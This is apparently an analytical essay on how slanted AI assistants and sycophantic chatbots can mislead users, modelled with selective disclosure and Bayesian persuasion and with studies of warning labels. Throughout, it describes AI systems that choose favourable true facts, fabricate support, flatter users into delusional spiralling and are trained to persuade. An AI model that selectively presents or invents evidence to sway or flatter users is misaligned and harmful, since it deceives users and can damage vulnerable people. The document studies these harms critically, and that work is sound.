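| 5 | 88.4% | 52.4% | 95.7% |
| 10 | 98.3% | 51.6% | 99.7% |

Even when the claim is true, a fair assistant would show five favourable facts in a row only about 8% of the time, while a slanted one would almost always do so. The warned user therefore quickly learns which kind she has, and each favourable fact from the third to the ninth makes her less sure of the claim. After that, her belief in the claim slowly rises again, because a slanted assistant finds a favourable fact slightly more often when the claim is true. The naive user treats the same run as overwhelming proof of the claim.

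By the tenth fact, the warned user knows nearly as much about the assistant as she would have learned from a rule disclosure, but she has learned almost nothing about the claim. Once she is certain that the assistant selects each fact from ten, it would take about 68 more favourable facts to change her belief in the claim as much as a single fact picked at random would.

The reader's inference also depends on knowing how mixed the evidence should be. Suppose that facts were favourable 95% of the time for true claims and 5% for false ones. A fair assistant would then produce ten favourable facts in a row for 60% of true claims, so a one-sided answer would be normal. An expert may know how mixed the evidence on her question should be, but someone who asks an assistant because the subject is new to her probably doesn't.

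A sender that understands this reasoning will not present only favourable facts. In the example, a single unfavourable fact at the start would cut the user's suspicion from 50% to 0.6%, so the sender can look fair while giving up little by making an occasional admission. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) mentions a model by Dziuda in which the sender discloses unfavourable evidence to pass for honest.

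Gao worked out that a sender with a lot of data would drop just enough unfavourable observations to imitate the data that a better product would naturally generate. Suppose that good dishwashers get 60% favourable reviews and bad ones 40%. A bad machine with 300 reviews has 120 favourable and 180 unfavourable. If the assistant leaves out 100 of the unfavourable ones, it can report 200 reviews, 60% of them favourable, just as it would for a good machine with 200 reviews.

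A rational shopper knows that this can happen and discounts every such report. In Gao's model, the losers include sellers of good products and sellers with little data, who show everything they have and still face her scepticism. Hiding data works only when she doesn't know how much the sender started with, and as that uncertainty vanishes, the outcome approaches full disclosure. If the product page stated that the machine had 300 reviews, she could tell that a summary of 200 had left out a hundred.

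## Bayesian persuasion of a user who knows the method

Bayesian persuasion, unlike hiding data, works even when the user knows exactly what evidence the sender has gathered. Kamenica and Gentzkow studied a sender that chooses a rule for producing evidence, lets the user see the rule, and reports every result truthfully. This sender can still get a perfectly rational user to do what it wants more often than she would if she knew all the facts.

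### The prosecutor and the judge

In their example, a prosecutor wants to convict every defendant and a judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The law requires him to report whatever he finds, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

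Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30%. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that is only partly accurate. Take 100 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty:

1. He makes sure that all 30 guilty defendants get a "guilty" result, since missing one would only cost him a conviction.
2. He lets some innocent defendants get a "guilty" result too. The judge will convict everyone in this group as long as at least half of them are guilty, so there is room for 30 innocent people.
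3. The other 40 innocent defendants get an "innocent" result.

An innocent defendant therefore gets a "guilty" result with probability 30/70, or 3/7. The judge convicts 60 of the 100, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions. Each "guilty" result leaves her exactly 50% sure of guilt, and the model assumes that she then convicts. This assumption has little effect on the result, because a prosecutor who aimed for 51% would still get about 59% of defendants convicted. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) shows that in almost all models with finitely many choices, the sender's payoff does not depend on how an indifferent user decides.

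Bayes' rule requires the judge's posteriors to average to her prior, but the prosecutor can produce any distribution of posteriors that meets this constraint by choosing a suitable investigation. Here 60% of cases end at a posterior of 50% and 40% end at zero, so the average is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%, which is her prior.

This constraint gives the maximum for any prior and threshold. Suppose the sender gets its way in some share of cases. The user's posterior must reach the threshold in each of them, so these cases alone contribute at least the share times the threshold to the average posterior. The average equals the prior, so, when the prior is below the threshold:

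largest share of cases = prior ÷ threshold

For the prosecutor, this is 30% ÷ 50% = 60%.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also give a method for more complicated decisions. Plot the sender's payoff, v, against the user's belief, μ. By splitting cases between two beliefs, the sender can reach any point on the straight line between two points of the graph. The best it can do is therefore the lowest concave curve that never falls below the graph, called the concave envelope or concave closure:

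V(μ) = the largest z for which (μ, z) lies in the convex hull of the graph of v

The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains the graph. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 for beliefs below 50% and 1 from there on, so V(μ) = 2μ up to 50%, and V(0.3) = 0.6. The sender gains from persuasion wherever V lies above v. The prosecutor gains because the judge's decision jumps at 50%. If the sender's payoff rose in a straight line with the user's belief, V would equal v and no rule would help the sender.

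### The same rule in a shopping assistant

Suppose that a dishwasher suits 30 of every 100 shoppers who ask about it, and that a shopper buys it if she thinks it at least 50% likely to suit her. The retailer's assistant can use the prosecutor's method by choosing what to check and then truthfully reporting everything it finds. If it asks about the width of the kitchen and the size of the household but never about the hardness of the water, all 30 shoppers the machine suits might pass, along with 30 of the 70 it doesn't suit. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) applies the theory to a similar problem, in which an algorithm chooses which true features of a case to show a person.

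Hiding results wouldn't help the assistant. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that letting the sender hide results doesn't change the possible outcomes, as long as the receiver knows which tests the sender chose and can verify the results it shows. A shopper who knew about the check would treat a missing result as a failed one.

The table compares four shoppers. A decision is correct if she buys a machine that suits her or declines one that does not.

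| Shopper | Share who buy | Share who decide correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, with an assistant that recommends the machine to everyone | 100% | 30% |
| Knows the retailer's optimal rule | 60% | 70% |
| Gets no advice | 0% | 70% |
| Sees all the evidence | 30% | 100% |

A warning that taught naive shoppers the assistant's rule would raise correct decisions from 30% to 70%. Once they knew that the assistant recommended the machine to everyone, they would ignore the recommendation, and the retailer would have to switch to a rule that gave them some information.

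But the shopper who knows the new rule does no better than one who gets no advice, because the retailer has made its recommendations just accurate enough for her to follow. The advice only changes the kind of mistake shoppers make, from 30 in 100 missing a machine that would suit them to 30 in 100 buying one that doesn't.

A stronger warning cannot close the gap between 70% and 100%, because she lacks only the answer to the question about water that the assistant did not ask.

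The 100% figure assumes that she can interpret the full evidence. *Inform and persuade* (2026) considers a well-meaning expert who advises someone prone to misreading evidence, such as a patient deciding whether to take a malaria drug that is dangerous for people with an enzyme deficiency. Better information can harm such a person, but the paper finds that full disclosure is still the expert's best policy.

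### Does an assistant commit to a rule?

The prosecutor's result requires commitment, which *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides into three parts. The sender chooses a rule beforehand, honestly tells the user what it is, and then follows it.

A deployed assistant fits the first part fairly well. Its weights and instructions are in place before the shopper arrives, like a school's grading policy, which is one of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples of commitment. The third part is less secure, because the operator can change the instructions overnight or use different ones for different customers, and retailers don't normally register their prompts with an outside body. Kamenica and Gentzkow's strongest examples have outside enforcement. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and medical journals require researchers to register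 a trial before they enrol anyone.

The second part mostly fails, since users do not normally see an assistant's instructions. Even if the shopper read the instruction "promote our dishwashers", she could not learn from it that three in seven unsuitable customers get a recommendation, or detect a slant that came from training.

If commitment fails, the retailer gains no extra power over a rational shopper. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives a sender more than it could get by committing. Sales therefore cannot exceed 60% if shoppers reason correctly about whatever the retailer does, but this limit does not apply to naive shoppers.

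Users might learn the rule from experience. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2025) models a user who estimates the rule from past rounds and finds out the truth after each one. The paper shows that the sender can lose more from the user's uncertainty about the rule when its messages leave her close to the point where she would change her decision. The prosecutor's rule leaves her exactly at that point.

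For example, suppose each shopper looks at 25 past recommendations and trusts the assistant only if more than half turned out well. Under the optimal rule, half of shoppers will have seen too many bad recommendations to trust it, so sales will fall from 60% to 30%. If the retailer makes its recommendations 60% accurate, it can recommend the machine to only half of its customers, but 85% of shoppers will trust it and 42% will buy. About 78% of decisions will then be correct, so shoppers who are still learning can do better than those who know the rule. However, people buy dishwashers too rarely to learn this way, which better suits cheap, frequent purchases whose faults show quickly.

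Public statistics could replace personal experience. Lin and Liu (2024), in *Credible Persuasion*, call a rule credible if the sender cannot profit by tampering with its messages without changing how often each one is sent. Suppose everyone can see that the assistant recommends the machine to 60% of people who ask. The retailer could cheat only by having it recommend the machine to some unsuitable customers in place of suitable ones. If the retailer earns the same from every sale, it gains nothing by doing this, and Lin and Liu prove that every rule is credible for such a sender.

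*Persuasion for the long run* finds that a public record of past accuracy can also replace commitment, without reducing the sender's payoff, if the record consists of coarse summary statistics. Such a record would make the retailer's rule believable but no better for the shopper. The rule requires only that half of the recommendations turn out well, and a published accuracy score of 50% would confirm that they do.

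A sender that keeps its public promise may still run further tests in secret and report only the helpful ones. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* shows that this possibility can hurt the sender. It does no harm when the shopper is only deciding whether to buy one machine, because a shopper with 50% confidence in the machine already buys it and one with zero confidence will not change her mind. But if the retailer also sells a premium model, and its public test leaves her just convinced enough to buy the basic one, the retailer is tempted to run a secret test and report only a good result. If she is unsure enough about how many such tests it can run, her suspicion leaves the retailer worse off than it would be with full commitment.

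### When the sender sometimes breaks its rule

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) analyses a sender whose announced rule governs only some of its messages. The sender chooses the rest freely after learning the truth, and the user cannot tell which messages follow the rule.

Suppose the retailer publishes a rule for its assistant, but its sales department secretly overrides some of the answers and always recommends the machine. If the department overrides three answers in seven, the retailer can compensate by making the published rule perfectly accurate. The overrides then produce recommendations for 30 of the 70 unsuitable customers, the same number as under the optimal rule. If the department overrides more than that, a recommendation leaves shoppers less than 50% confident that the machine suits them, even if the published rule is perfectly accurate,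 and the share who buy drops from 60% to zero. Shoppers make the correct decision 70% of the time in both cases.

A user with more than two choices can gain from a less credible sender. In an example from Lipnowski and colleagues, a head of state wants a firm to invest and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm makes a large investment if it is at least 75% sure the economy is good, no investment if it is at least 75% sure the economy is bad, and a small investment otherwise.

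If the bank is fully independent, the leader commissions a report that is right 75% of the time, and the firm's expected profit is 0.25, the same as with no report. If the leader can override the bank a third of the time, she has to commission a perfectly accurate report to be believed, and the firm's profit rises to 0.33. With more frequent overrides, she can't persuade the firm to make the large investment even with a perfect report, and the firm's profit falls back to 0.25. Doubt about whether a sender follows its rule can therefore benefit a user, but only if the sender can still persuade the user with better evidence.

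Commitment has a different effect when the sender can withhold facts but cannot invent them. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) compares this case with one where the sender can invent facts. With verifiable facts and no commitment, the user gets full information through unravelling, because she infers from silence that the product is bad. A sender that can commit prevents this inference by promising to stay silent about good products as well, which lets it hide bad products among them. With a prior of 30% and a threshold of 50%, the paper's formulas give the user full information as long as the announced rule governs less than 70% of messages, and less information above that level.

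A rule-disclosure law that made retailers publish a rule and keep to it would also give them the power to commit. If shoppers could verify every fact and were suspicious of silence, such a law could reduce the share of correct decisions from 100% to 70%. That risk is mostly theoretical for AI assistants, which seldom meet the conditions for unravelling. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) shows that even without commitment, full disclosure is not guaranteed when the user has only a few options.

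### Laboratory tests of the theory

Fréchette and colleagues tested these predictions on 384 students at New York University. An urn held one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver, who stood in for the user, won $2 for guessing the colour of the drawn ball, and the sender won $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. The sender first chose a rule for choosing the message, which the receiver saw as exact probabilities. There was a 20%, 80% or 100% chance that this rule produced the message. Otherwise, the sender could privately revise the rule after seeing the ball. Senders in half of the groups could say anything, while those in the other half could stay silent but could not name the wrong colour.

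The table shows how informative the messages were, measured as the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfect Bayesian would have made. A value of 1 means the messages revealed the colour completely.

| Messages | Result | 20% commitment | 80% commitment | 100% commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | Predicted | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Verifiable | Observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
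| Unverifiable | Predicted | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unverifiable | Observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Commitment made verifiable messages less informative and unverifiable messages more informative, as the theory predicted, but both effects were smaller than expected. The researchers attribute much of the gap to "commitment blindness": some senders acted as if they could not commit. With verifiable messages, this led them to reveal more than was in their interest. Users of commercial assistants may not benefit from the same mistake, because a retailer can find a profitable rule by comparing sales under many versions of a prompt, without understanding the theory.

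The receivers' behaviour is more relevant to warnings, because they were told the sender's rule as fully as any disclosure could state it. In a simpler version with full commitment and two possible messages, Fréchette and colleagues found that receivers guessed red 57% of the time when the rule and message made red the likelier colour, and 11% of the time when they made it less likely. Receivers therefore used the rule, but they also took messages at face value. When red was the less likely colour, they guessed it 21% of the time after a "red" message and 5% of the time after a "blue" one. About a quarter of receivers applied a threshold close to that of a perfect Bayesian, while some of the others were too sceptical and some too gullible.

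Students who saw exact probabilities and practised for 25 rounds thus still fell some way short of the theory's ideal user. A shopper who reads a one-line warning in small print will probably fall further short.

### Language models as strategic persuaders

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used the theory to test AI senders. They took 475 claims from debate sites and earlier persuasion studies and had one language model try to raise another's support for each claim on a seven-point scale. The receiver was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that, like the senders, is now old. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest of the seven senders, raised support by 0.23 points with a single message and by 1.27 points over three rounds. GPT-4o raised it by 0.06 and 0.62 points.

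The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a model with only three billion parameters, rewarding it for successful persuasion. Its gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points. It also improved against a receiver that it had not trained with, from 1.34 to 1.67. An operator could therefore train a small model to persuade without having to work out a rule.

The experiment tests persuasive skill more than Bayesian persuasion in the strict sense, because the sender never announced a rule for the receiver to take into account. The results depended heavily on the receiver. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved one small model, Mistral 7B, by 1.48 points, over six times as much as it moved Llama. Forty-five people reviewed a sample of the conversations, though nobody tried to persuade them. Their ratings suggested that Llama's changes of opinion were reasonable in direction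 and size.

### A user who demands better evidence

The prosecutor's formula also shows how a user could get more information from the same sender. If the shopper refused to buy unless she was 90% sure the machine suited her, the retailer could sell to at most 30% ÷ 90%, or a third, of its customers. To reach that maximum, it would have to recommend the machine to all 30 suitable people in every 100 and to only about three unsuitable ones.

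| Certainty that the shopper demands | Share who buy | Share who decide correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 60% | 50% | 80% |
| 75% | 40% | 90% |
| 90% | 33% | 97% |

She gets these results from the same biased assistant, without getting any better at interpreting evidence. Fréchette and colleagues tested the idea with another 72 students by changing the prizes so that receivers needed to be 75% sure before guessing red. Senders provided better evidence under the new prizes. A Bayesian's average belief in red would have been 42 percentage points higher when the ball was red than when it was blue, up from 30 under the old prizes. In theory this gap should have grown from 25 to 63 points, and a sizeable minority of senders used rules that were too weak to persuade a rational receiver.

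The shopper's demand must be credible. If the retailer's recommendations are 60% accurate and she considers the two kinds of mistake equally bad, she does better by following them than by refusing, and a retailer that expects her to give in has no reason to make them more accurate. Lin and colleagues treat this as a bargaining problem. The user can always ignore the sender, and she gains if she can commit to doing so whenever its rule doesn't satisfy her. They argue that the sender's leverage comes mostly from making the first offer, and less from knowing more than the user.

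One shopper can hardly commit herself in this way, but a company could through its purchasing policy, and software that makes purchases could be set to a fixed threshold. A demand is also credible if it reflects what the shopper really wants. If she thinks buying an unsuitable machine is nine times as bad as missing a suitable one, she should insist on a 90% probability that the machine is suitable.

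A shopper can learn from a warning how much weight to give a recommendation, but not how sure she should be before she buys. If she discounts correctly, she will still buy at 50%. A warning that made her discount too much could accidentally make her require more certainty. For example, if she divided the correct odds by nine, she would buy only when the true odds were at least 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. Her suspicion would be a mistake, but a retailer that knew about it would have to improve its recommendations to sell to her. If she dismissed every recommendation, however good, the retailer would have no reason to improve them.

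The warning would also have to make many shoppers more demanding. Suppose the retailer uses one rule for everyone, and some shoppers demand 90% certainty before buying while the rest demand 50%. Recommendations that are 50% accurate sell to 60% of the less demanding shoppers and to none of the others. Recommendations that are 90% accurate sell to a third of both groups. The more accurate rule earns the retailer more only if over four-ninths (about 44%) of shoppers are demanding. If a warning made 30% of them demanding, the retailer would keep the less accurate rule. The demanding shoppers would then buy nothing and be right 70% of the time, the same as with no advice.

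An assistant that can tell the two groups apart can give accurate recommendations to shoppers who ask hard questions and weaker ones to everyone else. The flight-booking models that Wu and colleagues tested already varied their advice with the customer's apparent wealth.

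## Flattering chatbots and users who know they may be flattered

A flattering chatbot supports whatever its user says, while a retailer's assistant always pushes in the same direction. Both can leave people certain of something false. *The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) recounts the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. The Human Line Project has documented nearly 300 cases of this kind.

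In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether delusional spiraling could happen to someone who reasons perfectly. They simulated one user who doesn't know that chatbots flatter and another who knows that hers might. The second simulation in effect tests a general warning that every user reads, believes and applies correctly.

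### The model

The user wants to know whether a claim is true. In the paper's example, vaccines are either safe or dangerous, and in fact they are safe. She starts at 50%, and each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she thinks it 70% likely that vaccines are safe, she says that they are safe 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately looks up two facts. Each points to "safe" with probability 3/5. If vaccines were dangerous, the probability would be 2/5.
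3. The bot tells her one fact. If the reply is impartial, it is one of the two at random. If the reply is flattering, it is whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The sycophancy rate is the probability that a reply is flattering. When a bot has no fact that supports the user's view, a fabricating bot invents one, while a factual bot has to report a true fact even if that fact contradicts her. The naive user takes every reply as impartial. The informed user knows how flattering replies work but not how common they are, and she initially treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

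The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven sycophancy rates. They called a conversation catastrophic if the user at any point became 99% confident in the false claim. The baseline is the share of conversations with an impartial bot that were catastrophic.

| User | Fabricating bot | Factual bot |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Catastrophes exceed the baseline at every sycophancy rate from 10% and reach half of all conversations at 100% | Fewer catastrophes, but still above the baseline from 10% |
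| Informed | Far fewer catastrophes, but above the baseline at rates from 10% to 50%; they decline from 60% | Far fewer than for naive users, but above the baseline from 20% upward |

The paper plots the naive users' results on a scale that runs to 60% and the informed users' results on one that runs to 1.5%. Informing users therefore removed most of the danger, though it worked less well against the factual bot than against the fabricating one.

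### How true facts mislead the naive user

Each reply multiplies or divides the naive user's odds by 1.5, so she becomes 99% confident in the false claim once the replies supporting it outnumber the others by 12. With an impartial bot, the chance that this ever happens is (2/3)^12, or 0.8%. The table gives the chance for other bots under the same rules, with no limit on the length of the conversation. The last column is for a modified model in which the bot can choose from ten facts in each round.

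| Sycophancy rate | Fabricating bot | Factual bot with two facts | Factual bot with ten facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 31% | 6% | 30% |
| 100% | 50% | 15% | 49% |

The more the user leans toward the false claim, the more often she voices it, and the more often the bot supports it. Once she is more than 71% confident in the claim, most replies from a factual bot that always flatters will support it, even though 60% of the facts the bot looks up are evidence against it. This weakens the protection that Chandra and colleagues thought the user might get from seeing many true facts over 100 rounds.

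The last column shows that a ban on fabrication helps much less when the bot has more facts to choose from. With ten, it can almost always find one that supports her. A chatbot that searches the web has far more than ten, so the simulations probably overstate how much factual accuracy protects naive users.

Real conversations show a similar feedback loop. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses chat logs from people who had developed delusions. In these logs, 28.6% of the chatbots' messages and 15.3% of the users' messages endorsed a delusion. A statistical model fitted the logs much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user as well as the user's influence on the chatbot. The logs can't show how common these feedback loops are, because they come only from conversations that went wrong.

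### Why selected truths are harder to detect

An informed user can estimate the sycophancy rate from how often the bot agrees with her. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selecting facts is harder to detect statistically than inventing them, and the agreement rates in their model explain why.

| Bot | Agrees when the user is right | Agrees when the user is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 60% | 40% |
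| Factual, always flatters | 84% | 64% |
| Fabricating, always flatters | 100% | 100% |

Users can soon detect a fabricating bot that always flatters. Even when the user is right, nine agreements in a row are about 99 times as likely from such a bot as from an impartial one. This explains why catastrophes become rarer at high sycophancy rates.

Suppose instead that the bot agrees with the user in a little over 60% of rounds. She may be right and talking to an impartial bot, or wrong and talking to a factual bot that always flatters. The agreement rates, 60% and 64%, are so close that she would need well over a thousand rounds to tell them apart with the same confidence.

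The user could find out much sooner whether the bot is flattering her by arguing the other side. An impartial bot would agree with the opposite opinion only 40% of the time if her own was right, while a flattering bot would agree with it 84% of the time if her own was wrong. But the user in the model voices each opinion in proportion to how strongly she believes it, so she argues the other side less often as she grows more confident.

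### A limit on how often an informed user goes wrong

The paper's title says that flattery causes delusional spiralling "even in ideal Bayesians". For the informed user, however, a theorem in probability limits how often this can happen. Her odds on the false claim start at 1, and after any number of rounds they are:

odds on the false claim = P(replies | the claim is true) ÷ P(replies | the claim is false)

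Each new reply multiplies these odds by its own likelihood ratio. Because the claim is in fact false, each possible reply r occurs with probability P(r | false). If her model of the bot is correct, the average multiplier is therefore:

sum over r of P(r | false) × [P(r | true) ÷ P(r | false)] = sum over r of P(r | true) = 1

So her odds behave like a gambler's stake in a fair game: they may rise or fall, but their average stays at 1. To be 99% confident in the false claim, she must reach odds of 99 to 1. If more than one conversation in 99 ever got there, those conversations alone would lift the average above 1. Ville's inequality makes this argument precise:

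P(odds ever reach 99) ≤ 1/99, or about 1.0%

The limit holds for conversations of any length, with both fabricating and factual bots. It applies to the average danger across the sycophancy rates the user considers possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, so the danger at one particular rate can be higher. If she gave equal weight to the eleven rates in the simulations, the limit for any single rate would be 11/99, or 11%.

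The results for informed users, on their scale of up to 1.5%, fit this limit. Konigsberg repeated the simulation with 50 rounds and found that fewer than 0.2% of informed users ended up deluded at every sycophancy rate, compared with 44.5% of naive users when the rate was 80%. He ran only 800 to 1,500 conversations with informed users per setting, which is too few to measure such rare events well.

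A user who rightly trusts an impartial bot still reaches a catastrophe 0.8% of the time, because the facts sometimes mislead by chance. An informed user with a flattering bot runs about the same risk. The paper correctly finds that her risk exceeds the baseline, but with 10,000 conversations per setting, a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point is statistically significant.

Chandra and colleagues answer this kind of point by citing a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. The limit is also much looser for weaker beliefs, and people often act on less than 99% confidence. An informed user could become 90% confident in the false claim in up to one conversation in nine, and 75% confident in up to one in three.

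No such limit applies to the naive user, because her model of the bot is wrong. She assumes that only 40% of replies will support a claim if it is false. When she states a false claim to a factual bot that always flatters, 64% of replies support it, and her odds that it is true grow by an average of 20% per round. With a fabricating bot, they grow by 50%. A user who has read a warning but thinks flattery is much rarer than it is would fall between the naive user and one who knows the true rate. The paper cites Fanous and colleagues, who measured sycophancy rates of 50% to 70% in leading models in 2025.

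Chandra and colleagues compare their result to the prosecutor's persuasion of the judge. The analogy is imperfect because the prosecutor always wants a conviction, while the bot has no fixed goal. It would have confirmed the truth just as readily if the user had stated it, so her false belief is a by-product of the conversation.

### What the informed user fails to learn

An informed user whose bot always flatters and fabricates soon learns to ignore it, so their belief stays near 50%. Over 100 rounds, the bot looks up 200 facts, which together would typically favour the truth by about ten million to one.

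She can do better with a factual bot. If she knew that it always flattered, she would multiply her odds by 1.31 when it agreed with her and divide them by 2.25 when it did not, because it would contradict her only if both facts were against her. On average, she would approach the truth slightly faster than with an impartial bot. This advantage depends on the bot having only two facts per round. If it had ten, she would learn almost nothing from its agreement. She is also held back by uncertainty about the sycophancy rate, which a rule disclosure would resolve but a general warning does not.

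In the model, the user also has no source except the bot. Outside sources would help an informed user, since she could follow them and ignore the chatbot. But if a naive user was already sure of the false claim and her factual bot always flattered, she would have to read about 1.4 independent facts per reply just to stop the replies from strengthening her belief, and five per reply if the bot fabricated.

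Konigsberg added a friend who talks to the user after her conversation with the bot and takes what she says at face value. He measured "contagion" as the gap between the friend's average confidence in the truth and what it would have been with an impartial bot. Although almost none of the informed users were deluded, they caused 85% to 95% as much contagion as naive users. Konigsberg concluded that informed users pass on a subtle bias that their friends can't detect.

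But his measure doesn't separate bias from missing information. When a fabricating bot flatters in every reply, its replies carry no information about which claim is true, so both kinds of user leave their friends 50% confident in the truth on average, where they began. This is because half of the naive users are sure of the truth and half are sure of the falsehood, while informed users have learned nothing. The informed user's friend misses out on about ten percentage points of confidence in the truth but does not become deluded. When the bot was factual and the user informed, the gap was too small to detect.

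### People who noticed the flattery

The informed user in the model dislikes being wrong and gets no pleasure from praise. Real users may notice flattery and continue the conversation. The trade publication PPC Land reports that Chandra and colleagues cite Torres and another user, Allan Brooks, who both kept spiralling after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them. A former OpenAI researcher found that Brooks's chatbot had agreed with him in 86% of exchanges. In the model, agreement that frequent would soon have made an informed user discount the bot. The model can show how a rational person might be misled without noticing, but it doesn't explain why someone who had noticed would continue.

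Many people don't notice when a chatbot is flattering them. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) had 24 novices fix faulty machine-learning programs using two chatbots, one much more agreeable than the other. Only seven described a difference related to agreeableness, and half saw no difference. Some blamed their own questions for the poor answers. One participant knew they relied too much on the agreeable chatbot, but explained, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

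A neutral tone makes flattery harder to spot. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), 224 Americans discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. All versions had the same information, but some gave supporters only the benefits and sceptics only the risks, much like the factual bot in the model. When this chatbot also paid compliments, participants found it less authentic than a balanced one, and 26 people voiced suspicion, including one who called it a "yes man". When it kept a neutral tone, participants rated it more authentic than the balanced version. Six people appreciated its agreement, particularly when they thought their own arguments were good. The conversations did not change attitudes overall, so the study provides more evidence about detection than about harm.

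Reactions to detected flattery vary. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), a study of 100 people, those whose chatbot gave false answers to please them relied on it 58% of the time, and their trust in it fell. The model's informed user responds to a fabricating bot in the same way. By contrast, participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) trusted a flattering chatbot more than a non-flattering one and were more willing to return to it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found both responses in online discussions of ChatGPT. Some users feared that it would encourage bad decisions, while others valued its validation as emotional support.

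*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) asked 34 young adults to compare manipulative replies with neutral ones. When participants recognised the manipulation, they still preferred the manipulative reply 18% of the time. The figure was 32% for excessive flattery and 3% for unrequested product recommendations. One participant said that flattery was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". These results suggest that a warning about a sales motive may put people off more than a warning about flattery, although the participants were judging written examples, not advice about their own lives.

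*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* tested warnings in an experiment where 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner throughout the chat saying that the AI "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and others saw the same banner with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

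Both banners lowered trust in the chatbot by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. People's belief that they had been in the right fell by only 0.08 and 0.09. Neither drop was distinguishable from zero, although the data allow for a reduction of up to about 0.2. Neither banner made people reliably more willing to apologise or make amends. People also felt just as understood and cared for as without a warning. The researchers suggest that flattery may work through these feelings, which would not change if people gave the chatbot's evidence less weight.

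## Why people discount a disclosed bias too little

The banners on the flattering chatbot lowered people's trust in it but hardly changed what they concluded from it. Decades earlier, psychologists found a similar gap in people who knew they had heard only one side of a dispute.

### Judging a case from one side

In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave students short accounts of six legal disputes. Some students acted as jurors, who read both sides' arguments and voted. The others read the neutral background to every case, plus the plaintiff's arguments in two cases and the defendant's in another two. Everyone then estimated how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff.

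The instructions for every case reminded the non-jurors that the jurors had seen more than they had. The arguments on each side were predictable and added no facts to the background, so students could have worked out much of what the other side would say, but they mostly didn't. Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, and those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. The jurors predicted 11.3. When actors delivered longer arguments on video, the gap between the two one-sided groups grew from about three votes to five.

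Hearing one side also made people more confident. The researchers asked the students for a range they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. Those who had read one side gave slightly narrower ranges than the jurors, although their predictions were no more accurate, and those who had read the plaintiff's side were less accurate. The researchers think this is because people judge evidence by how coherent it is, and one side's story is more coherent than two conflicting ones. The bias was largest when both sides had strong arguments.

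These students knew which side they had heard, that another side existed and what the facts were, which is more than most disclosures would tell a user. They were in a similar position to someone reading the slanted summaries that Giannouris and colleagues collected, most of which included every fact.

Asking a single question helped far more than the reminders. In another experiment, half of the students rated whether the unseen arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read before they made their predictions. The gap between the two sides fell from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, these students expected the unseen side to be only slightly weaker, so they could judge it reasonably well when asked. A notice might therefore work better as a question, such as "How strong is the case against this dishwasher?" But the shopper would find it harder to answer than the students did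 because she lacks the background facts.

### Forgetting what is hidden

Economists call this error selection neglect, which means treating the evidence one sees as if nobody had selected it. Suppose that six people rate a dishwasher from 1 to 5 and an app hides every rating below 3. A shopper who knows this sees a 4 and a 5. The other four ratings must be 1s or 2s, so if 1s and 2s are equally common, she should estimate an average of 2.5. If she neglects selection completely, she will estimate 4.5.

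In experiments on problems of this kind in *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017), some participants corrected fully for the missing information, while many gave exactly the answer that complete neglect predicts. So if a warning halves the average shift in opinion, every user may have discounted by half, or half of them may have discounted fully and the rest not at all. In the second case, many users have no protection, but the average doesn't show this. The paper's 2020 version traces the errors to what comes to people's minds in a particular context. That fits the effect of the question about the unseen side, which brought the missing arguments to mind without supplying them.

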